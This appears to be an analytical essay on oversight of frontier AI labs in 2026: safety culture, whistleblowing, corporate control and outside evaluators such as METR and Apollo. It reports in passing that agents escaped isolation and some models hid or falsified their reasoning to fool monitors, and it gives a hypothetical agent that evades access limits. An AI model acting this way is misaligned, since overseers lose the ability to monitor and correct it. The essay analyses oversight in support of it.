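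One day's price can't support either story, because too many other things could also have moved the shares. They had already risen about 11% on the previous trading day and were up more than 3% before the market opened on Monday, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). MSCI, which compiles stock-market indexes, was about to add Anthropic to some of them, and funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares at that day's close. finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026) attributed the rise to a general rebound in AI stocks. The Nasdaq Composite index rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Subtracting that from Anthropic's 15.86% leaves more than 14 percentage points, but there is no way to divide them between the essay, the index funds and the rebound.

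The stock was also extremely volatile. It first traded at $111.50 on 19 November, fell to a low of $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $121.04 on 3 December, according to a German market report, *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day* suggests that the early fall was partly due to existing holders becoming free to sell up to 315 million shares on the first day.

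A direct loss from the delay would be too small to see among such swings. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $8 billion of revenue in six weeks. Its first price valued it at close to $2 trillion, which implies a value of roughly $1.6 trillion before the announcement. Even if it had lost all its revenue for six weeks, the loss would have been about half a percent of its value, and the shares often moved more than that in an hour. The larger possible loss, from falling behind a rival, depends on events that investors could only guess at.

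Most importantly, Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its prospectus in October, before it sold any shares to the public, so investors had already had a chance to allow for it. On 30 November they learned the exact minimum length of the delay, the 14-day wait, the staff moves and Amodei's plans for legislation. Some may have liked the legislation because it would burden smaller competitors more. Testing whether restraint lowers share prices would require many such announcements from several companies, and prices over months. That study isn't possible yet because Anthropic is the only listed company whose business is mainly frontier AI.

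### What would be stronger evidence

A long stop while a rival catches up would be much stronger evidence of a lab's willingness to hold back than any of the 2026 cases. The lab would have to find a danger it could not quickly fix, then halt the relevant training for longer than its lead over the next lab. The halt would have to include the smaller experiments that let the lab make up time, and continue after customers began to leave. An outsider would also need to have seen the original schedule and be able to confirm that the work had stopped.

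No lab has done this. The hold on Mythos comes closest in length and cost, if Amodei's account is right, but it only delayed a release. OpenAI's September pause affected more of the company's work, but it followed a summer of scandal. Labs may also never have needed to make such a stop, so the lack of one doesn't prove that they would refuse.

Anthropic faces a small test of whether it will hold back when waiting hurts it in January, when it must decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin pretraining. Starting on time would be reasonable if the work is finished and the company can show that it is. If the work is not finished and Google or OpenAI has taken the lead, extending the delay would hurt Anthropic far more than the first six weeks did.

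## Can people inside a lab raise the alarm and stop a launch?

If Anthropic's security work is unfinished in January and its leaders want to start pretraining anyway, the engineers doing the security work will know long before any outsider. Their knowledge helps only if they feel able to speak up and someone who hears them can overrule the leaders.

### Safety culture

Safety culture means the shared habits that determine whether people in an organisation report dangers and whether its leaders act on the reports. Nuclear experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the term after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The reactor had a dangerous design, and its operators had disabled safety systems to finish a test. In 1991 the same advisers defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes that ensure that, as an "overriding priority", safety issues get the attention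 they deserve.

Airlines learned a similar lesson in 1974, when a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes the names and shares the lessons. NASA cannot punish pilots, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for honest mistakes that pilots report promptly.

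In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how an organisation full of competent people can still go wrong. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber seals in the shuttles' booster rockets. Engineers first found a damaged seal after a flight in 1981, but that shuttle had come home safely, so they analysed the damage and judged it acceptable. When later flights came back with worse damage, they accepted that too. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying because of the cold weather, and their managers overruled them.

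Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept repeated small breaches because nothing bad follows. She found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and that each decision looked reasonable given the one before.

A run of harmless breaches is poor evidence of safety. If each breach has a 2% chance of causing disaster, ten in a row will pass harmlessly 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). Staff who have seen ten harmless breaches will feel reassured, even though the risk from the eleventh is still 2%.

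OpenAI's behaviour before the Hugging Face break-in partly fits this pattern. On 27 June its staff saw that supposedly isolated agents were using a message board, and let the run continue. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI did not follow its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. If the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times, staff may have come to regard an escape as routine. But the engineers Vaughan studied discussed the damaged seals for years, whereas OpenAI says that news of the message board never reached its leaders, which looks more like a failure to pass on bad news.

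#### How to measure it

Other industries measure culture with anonymous staff surveys, counts of reported near misses, and checks on what later happened to the people who reported them. The counts need careful interpretation, because a lab with no internal reports may have staff who are afraid to make them. When Amy Edmondson studied hospital teams in the 1990s, the better-run teams reported more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were less afraid to admit them.

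The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% of an AI lab's staff should agree in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and that the lab should have had no credible case of retaliation in the past two years. It also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, what these concern and how often staff appeal. It notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already publish whistleblowing statistics. All nine AI companies in its index scored zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work. Without published figures, outsiders have to judge the labs' culture from resignations, leaks and lawsuits.

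### What OpenAI's staff said in 2024 and 2025

Until May 2024, even former employees of OpenAI had a strong reason to keep quiet. That month, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said he had expected to give up most of his family's wealth.

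Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and bore his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms within days of the first report and released most former employees from their promises. But the terms may have silenced people for years, and OpenAI changed them only after a journalist found out.

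Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned the same month. He complained about the shortage of computing power and said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon took a similar job at Anthropic.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter on the "right to warn". Six of them signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal acts, while many of the dangers of AI came from conduct that was not yet illegal. It asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements against people who criticized them over risks, to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and outside experts, and to accept open criticism. It also asked them not to punish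 staff who went public after other channels had failed.

Employees were still taking their worries to journalists a year later, in April 2025. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's safety tests told the Financial Times that staff and outside testers now got days to assess a new model, when they had once had months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

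Both accounts could be true. Automated tests can do in an hour what once took a week, but they check for dangers that somebody has already thought of. A short schedule would miss a dangerous ability that testers discover only after two months of trying things out.

### Coxon's resignation and the November warnings

Jacob Coxon, the most prominent person to leave an AI lab in 2026, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September, he announced he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He said many executives try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private (Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*).

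Coxon thought Anthropic's safety work was sincere but too weak to withstand the pressure of the race. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his argument that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon thinks private companies should not be making this decision alone.

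His colleagues' reaction is better evidence about Anthropic's culture than his resignation. Two current employees publicly agreed with him, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Few companies would let a senior employee say that about their main product two months before going public.

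Still, Hubinger's comments were only a mild test of the freedom to dissent, because Dario Amodei himself warns of catastrophe. An employee would find it much harder to say in public that a particular model should not go on sale next week. Coxon's resignation didn't stop a launch either, as Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two weeks later.

The late-November warnings were about particular models that many employees thought were too dangerous to release. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, attributes the warnings to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two labs. They said some models had hidden their reasoning entirely or written a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives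 would put profits first or no longer appreciated how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to the delay in pretraining.

Mills's two dozen sources are a small share of the staff of two large companies. Even if they all worked at Anthropic, they would be only about half a percent of its roughly 5,300 employees. The report therefore shows that serious alarm exists, but not how common it is. Six days later, Amodei confirmed part of the report when he acknowledged, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule for frontier models and delayed pretraining. The report cannot have caused the pretraining delay, which was already in the October prospectus, but the same worries may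 have reached Amodei earlier through internal channels. If so, raising the alarm inside Anthropic had some effect.

### How much can we learn from people who leave?

People who resign in protest aren't a representative sample of a lab's staff, because contented people who move to a better-paid job don't write open letters about leaving. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 50 of them are badly frightened, and five of those 50 resign publicly. Every researcher who makes headlines will be frightened, even though 95% of the researchers are not.

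The people who stay are a selected group too, because those most worried about AI may never have applied. Those who stay also have good reasons to think well of their employer. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the combined shareholding of Anthropic's employees at an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. The typical employee has much less, especially if the total includes the founders. Still, most people would find it hard to judge a launch purely on its risks with so much money at stake.

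A departing employee's specific claims are therefore more useful than the number of departures. OpenAI could have answered Leike's complaint about computing power with figures. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports Coxon's prediction that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. His experience informs that prediction, but he can't know what will happen. He is a stronger witness on conditions inside the labs, particularly because he praised the sincerity of the employer he was leaving.

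### Policies on paper and in practice

The leading labs' written protections for whistleblowers are much better than they were in 2024, and state laws have begun to require some of them. The Future of Life Institute scored each company's policy on 29 points, such as whether it lets staff report anonymously and forbids retaliation.

| Lab | Policy score out of 10 | A gap in the policy | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
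| Anthropic | 5.7 | No separate channel for reports about executives | It renounced non-disparagement terms in severance agreements in July 2024 |
| Google | 5.6 | The full policy is not public | Repeated conflicts with staff who raised ethical objections |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | No fully anonymous channel through which investigators can reply | Resignations over safety, and the exit terms it dropped in 2024 |
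| Meta | 4.7 | No exception for safety in non-disparagement agreements | It is enforcing such an agreement against a former director |
| xAI | 1.0 | No public policy | Staff leaked documents about a project that recorded their faces |

The institute gave no points where it had no information, so the scores partly measure openness. Google's score depends heavily on its answers to the institute's survey, which the public can't check against the policy.

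Anthropic's policy allows anonymous reports and protects staff who tell outside safety bodies about a danger. But Anthropic scored zero for handling complaints about its chief executive, while OpenAI and Google got full marks. That gap matters a good deal for stopping a launch, because an engineer who thinks Amodei is about to release something dangerous needs a way to complain about him. Anthropic also scored zero for protecting staff who go to the press after other channels fail. None of the companies promises to keep checking for retaliation for a year after an investigation ends, even though a manager could easily wait a few months before retaliating.

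Meta's score is not far below the leaders', but a policy can mean little in practice. Sarah Wynn-Williams, who wrote a critical memoir about her time as a director at Facebook, faces a $50,000 penalty each time she breaks the agreement she signed when she left. The book is mostly not about AI, but the penalty could still deter a Meta safety researcher from speaking out.

OpenAI's record since 2024 is harder to judge. In January 2026, it fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination. She denies this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees might reasonably become more cautious about opposing a product, so companies with a good safety culture take care to explain such dismissals to their staff.

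### Who can say no?

A warning has to reach someone with the power to act on it. At most labs, the executives who answer for revenue also decide on launches, so it matters who can overrule or dismiss them.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group, and Altman, or someone he names, can reject its advice. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove this power. One argument for keeping it is that somebody accountable has to make the final decision, and an internal committee can be wrong too. But OpenAI could at least require its leaders to publish their reasons whenever they overrule the group.

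A second check on Altman is the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under the Foundation's control. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, who can dismiss Altman. The Foundation's board chooses its own members. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

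On paper, the committee has the strongest safety veto at any leading lab. Its members include Paul Christiano, a public critic of current training methods. But it belongs to the Foundation's board, which is closely tied to the company. When the new structure began, nearly every Foundation director, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The committee also depends on staff for information, and in June and July 2026 important news did not reach even the leaders handling the outage.

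#### Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, has five trustees. Anthropic explains that they choose new trustees in consultation with the company. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei, its CEO, directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it would have to act through directors who can.

NPR counts four of the seven directors as the trust's majority, but the trust has less control over the fourth. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten news-agency report, says that the trust elects three directors outright. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold a majority of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected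 to control. Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, sits on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

If this account is right, the trust can count on three of the seven votes in a dispute with the founders, which is the kind of dispute Anthropic created it for. To win, it would need the vote of the seventh director, who may well side with it but whom the founders' side had approved.

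The founders and employees can also overrule the trust by dissolving it. NPR reports that this would take the agreement of all seven co-founders and a majority of the shareholders' votes. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that it could happen in a dispute over, for example, delaying a model for a few months of extra tests. Requiring all seven founders to agree is a protection, since one worried founder could block the move. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the founders also have one vote each in deciding how to cast their joint share, so Amodei can't use it alone.

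The earlier rules were weaker in that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique written before Anthropic went public, complained that the public could not tell how easily shareholders could do this. The prospectus has since cleared up much of that uncertainty.

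Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation helps directors who want to be careful. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter's directors, who had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer in 2022 even if they distrusted him. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public interest against the price. But *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures that benefit.

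#### Google, Meta and xAI

Nobody outside management has a comparable safety veto at the other three labs. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, hold special shares that give them a slim majority of the votes, so together they can replace the board. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. Internal councils approve the response to a dangerous model, but the Future of Life Institute could not establish which of them, if any, can halt a release against the executives' wishes.

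Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive and controls a majority of its shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who could dismiss him. Meta told the institute that it was developing a way for staff to report AI dangers anonymously. The reports would go to an internal governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, all of whom work for Zuckerberg.

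xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which Musk runs and controls. xAI began as a benefit corporation but gave up that status, and was still claiming it in court in May 2025. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

| Lab | Who decides on a launch | Who appoints the overseers | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman or his delegate; the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release | The Foundation's board, which also chooses its own members | The company's board, whose directors the Foundation can remove |
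| Anthropic | Management, with approval from the board and trust for some risk reports | Trustees choose new trustees; the trust and shareholders elect directors | The board, where the trust is sure of three votes in seven |
| Google DeepMind | Executives, with internal councils | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom two founders have a majority of votes | Alphabet's board |
| Meta | Executives under Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, through his votes | Nobody, against his will |
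| xAI | Musk and his executives | Musk, through SpaceX | Nobody, against his will |

The one advantage of concentrated control is that Zuckerberg or Musk could stop a launch in an afternoon and no investor could reverse the decision, though this is reassuring only to people who trust their judgement.

### The five days in November 2023

The events at OpenAI in November 2023 show what can happen when overseers use their power. The non-profit board had full legal control of the company and owed no duty to investors. The board's six members were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

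On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, heard the news minutes before the public. By Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman jobs and was ready to hire any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Sutskever signed their letter. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

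OpenAI's board clearly had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it failed because the company's value lay in its staff and computers, and the staff could leave for a partner that owned the computers. The dismissal also threatened a sale of employees' shares that OpenAI was arranging at a valuation of about $86 billion, so many of them stood to lose money. On this reading, no board can stop a lab if its employees and main investor want to continue.

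The opposing reading is that the board lost because it explained itself badly. It gave the staff one vague sentence and refused to provide examples, even while employees were deciding whether to resign. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, had given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes, and had not told it in advance about the launch of ChatGPT. She said the directors had kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. Secrecy may have been necessary until Friday, but it badly damaged the board's position over the weekend because nobody was answering Altman's supporters.

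The crisis was also not a dispute about a launch. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. Employees who fought to keep a popular chief executive might react differently if directors showed them logs of a model breaking out of its test the week before.

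I find the second reading more persuasive about the speed of the collapse than about its cause.

A better explanation might have kept the support of some staff, but they would still have had shares to sell and a job offer from Microsoft. A board that wants to stop a launch therefore needs evidence it can publish the day it acts, and a prior agreement from its main supplier not to hire the lab's staff.

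Anthropic's trust would face similar pressures. The company's staff own far more valuable shares than OpenAI's did in 2023, and several rivals would be glad to hire them. But many joined because of the company's promises about safety, and might support dismissing a chief executive who had clearly broken them.

In 2023, 700 employees brought back a chief executive by threatening to leave, so a few hundred could probably stop a launch by refusing to work on it. Lab employees have not yet used that power in public. Coxon left by himself, Mills's sources stayed anonymous, and the employees who signed the open letter in July asked for ways to slow the whole industry but did not threaten to stop work at their own labs.

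## Can outside evaluators check what a lab does?

Employees who spot a danger usually own shares in the lab and answer to its managers. Outside evaluators have less to lose by reporting a danger, but they can report only what the lab lets them see.

### Four kinds of check

Suppose Larch, the imaginary maker of email agents, announces that its new agent rarely gets around access limits. An outsider could buy a subscription and try to make the agent misbehave. She could test the new version before Larch releases it. She could audit Larch by checking in its records whether it followed its own rules and reported the results honestly. Or she could work at Larch for months as an embedded evaluator, reading logs and talking to engineers, and perhaps find the agent's secret second account herself.

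| Check | What the evaluator sees | Who pays | Who may publish | Who must act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | A released model's answers, with the usual safeguards on | The evaluator | The evaluator, freely | Nobody |
| Test before release | A new model, sometimes with safeguards off and its reasoning visible | Donors, governments or the lab | The evaluator, often after the lab approves the text | The lab, if its own framework makes release depend on the result |
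| Audit | Internal reports, test records and answers from staff | Mostly donors so far | The evaluator, minus what the lab removes | The lab, if a law or its framework says so |
| Embedded evaluation | Code, training data, logs and staff | Donors or the lab | The evaluator, within limits that vary by contract | Nobody, under the 2026 agreements |

Anyone can test a public model without asking permission. METR's *Featured Research* lists several evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen that METR did without company involvement. But these tests happen only after release, and they don't cover stronger models that a lab uses only internally.

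Testers now get much more access before a release than they once did. When METR's predecessor examined GPT-4 in 2023, it warned that it could not judge the model reliably without testing the final version and training it further itself, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, another version without guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also required its communications and legal staff to approve what METR published, because it had shared sensitive information.

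Safeguards can change right up until launch, so even a good test may not cover the version customers get. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch, but the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. A lab can also release a model despite a clear warning, as OpenAI did with Astra.

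Audits can catch errors in a lab's reasoning that no test of a model would reveal. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". A single miscounted answer matters more in a small survey, and a reader who saw only the summary could not have spotted it.

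METR also ran a pilot in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents that the labs use internally. Each lab gave METR access to its most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the labs removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. Audits can therefore cover several rivals on similar terms, though all four labs took part voluntarily.

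### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Reuters reported in October that both companies had negotiated for significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic later became more open. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models.

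Anthropic cannot veto what this team publishes. It can demand the removal of information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. The biosecurity group SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Anthropic's arrangement is weaker, since a bank doesn't choose its examiners and a regulator can order a bank to change course.

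OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their tasks and terms differ a lot:

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with agreed models, periods and questions | Two reports, from which OpenAI may remove confidential evidence |
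| METR | Look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, and check whether its monitoring would catch it | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR may publish findings; the scope of the monitoring study was still open in November |
| Transluce | Judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are adequate and, in 2027, how it uses them in release decisions | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Transluce may publish findings |
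| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to monitor training and correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish findings |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the promise that OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also list the questions it could not assess. But it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI selects the employees, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). In many cases, it also approves the individual members of the evaluation teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

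These terms fall short of what Altman promised. The evaluators can speak only to staff chosen for them, a restriction few employees face, and Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. thezvi still welcomes the agreements, because the evaluators are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. OpenAI itself presented the agreements as part of its commitments under September's White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

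#### The dispute with Apollo

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports his complaint that OpenAI interpreted the whole assessment as covering only part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the plan. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side has named a specific request that OpenAI refused.

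Apollo has to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that tough tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. A single attempt would disprove the claim about internal use, but only very broad access could support that claim. If one attempt had occurred and Apollo saw a random tenth of OpenAI's internal use, Apollo would have a 90% chance of missing the attempt.

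Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, called the access insufficient and said Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would embarrass OpenAI but would be more useful than a reassuring one based on a narrow sample.

### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR's autumn study of Anthropic shows what an outsider can find with good access. The study began before Amodei's pledge and is separate from the embedded team's work. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because rapid self-improvement could leave the company little time to make new models safe.

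Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined test scores of unreleased models, figures on computing power and efficiency, and internal surveys and documents. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it also held about 15 interviews. The two Anthropic researchers who knew the subject best often met with METR's staff, though Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

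Anthropic combines many test results into a single index of ability. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025 and found that it rose 1.9 times as fast afterward (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). At the old rate, the last year's progress would have taken about 23 months (18 to 34 across that interval).

Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval because METR also had doubts about what the index measures. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

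METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with much uncertainty. Staff said in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They had answered casually, and making each person faster doesn't speed up a whole company by as much.

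No outsider could have made this estimate from public models alone, because it depended on three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes these models. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 in an earlier system card, before METR added the newer models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

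The finding matters for Anthropic's safety rules because the company's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether progress has doubled in speed. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the study and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed that threshold. This is uncertain because the confidence interval includes values above and below 2, and the index is only one way to measure progress. METR has no power to declare the threshold crossed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

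Readers also have to take much of the study on trust. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's findings depended on the removed material, and METR could disclose both the removal and that dependence. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

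An auditor whose client can hire someone more lenient next year has a reason to be lenient now. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a remedy for this conflict of interest.

Gujarat required many polluting plants to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions. Under the usual system, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Independent re-checks found that 59% did, so at least 52% of plants broke the limit but were reported as complying with it.

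The trial covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers chose half the plants at random for a new system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other engineers to re-check some of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit. Plants under the new system cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary), and the worst polluters cut theirs most.

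The researchers changed several things together, so the trial can't show which mattered most. The auditors also reported to a regulator that could fine or close plants. Without that threat, honest reports might have done much less to reduce pollution.

#### What AI evaluation lacks

AI evaluation already has one feature of the reformed system, because METR takes no payment for its evaluations. It is funded by donations, and METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR also published its unwelcome findings about Anthropic two weeks before the company's stock-market debut, which is good evidence that it isn't simply trying to please the company.

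But METR still needs the labs to give it access, and they also let it use their models for free in its research. A lab that disliked a report could choose another evaluator next time, whereas the plants in the reformed half of the Gujarat trial could not choose their auditors. Some evaluators are businesses rather than charities. Anthropic also works with Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture.

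WPXI reports that Amodei has proposed mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license. Licensing would keep out incompetent testers, but a lab could still pick the most lenient licensed tester. If labs had to pay into a central fund and the body running it appointed the evaluators, the system would be much closer to the Gujarat reform.

Choosing at random what evaluators inspect would be easier than assigning the evaluators at random, because few organisations can do this work and each has its own skills. Goodfire, for example, could not easily take over Apollo's task. Suppose that 5% of a lab's researchers know about a serious problem. If evaluators interviewed twenty researchers chosen at random, they would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of reaching at least one who knew about it, whereas a lab that chose the twenty itself could make sure they reached none.

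Evaluators also rarely check whether a lab has fixed the problems they found. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test its monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI later told them it had repaired the weaknesses they found in its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. Another short visit could establish whether the repairs were made.

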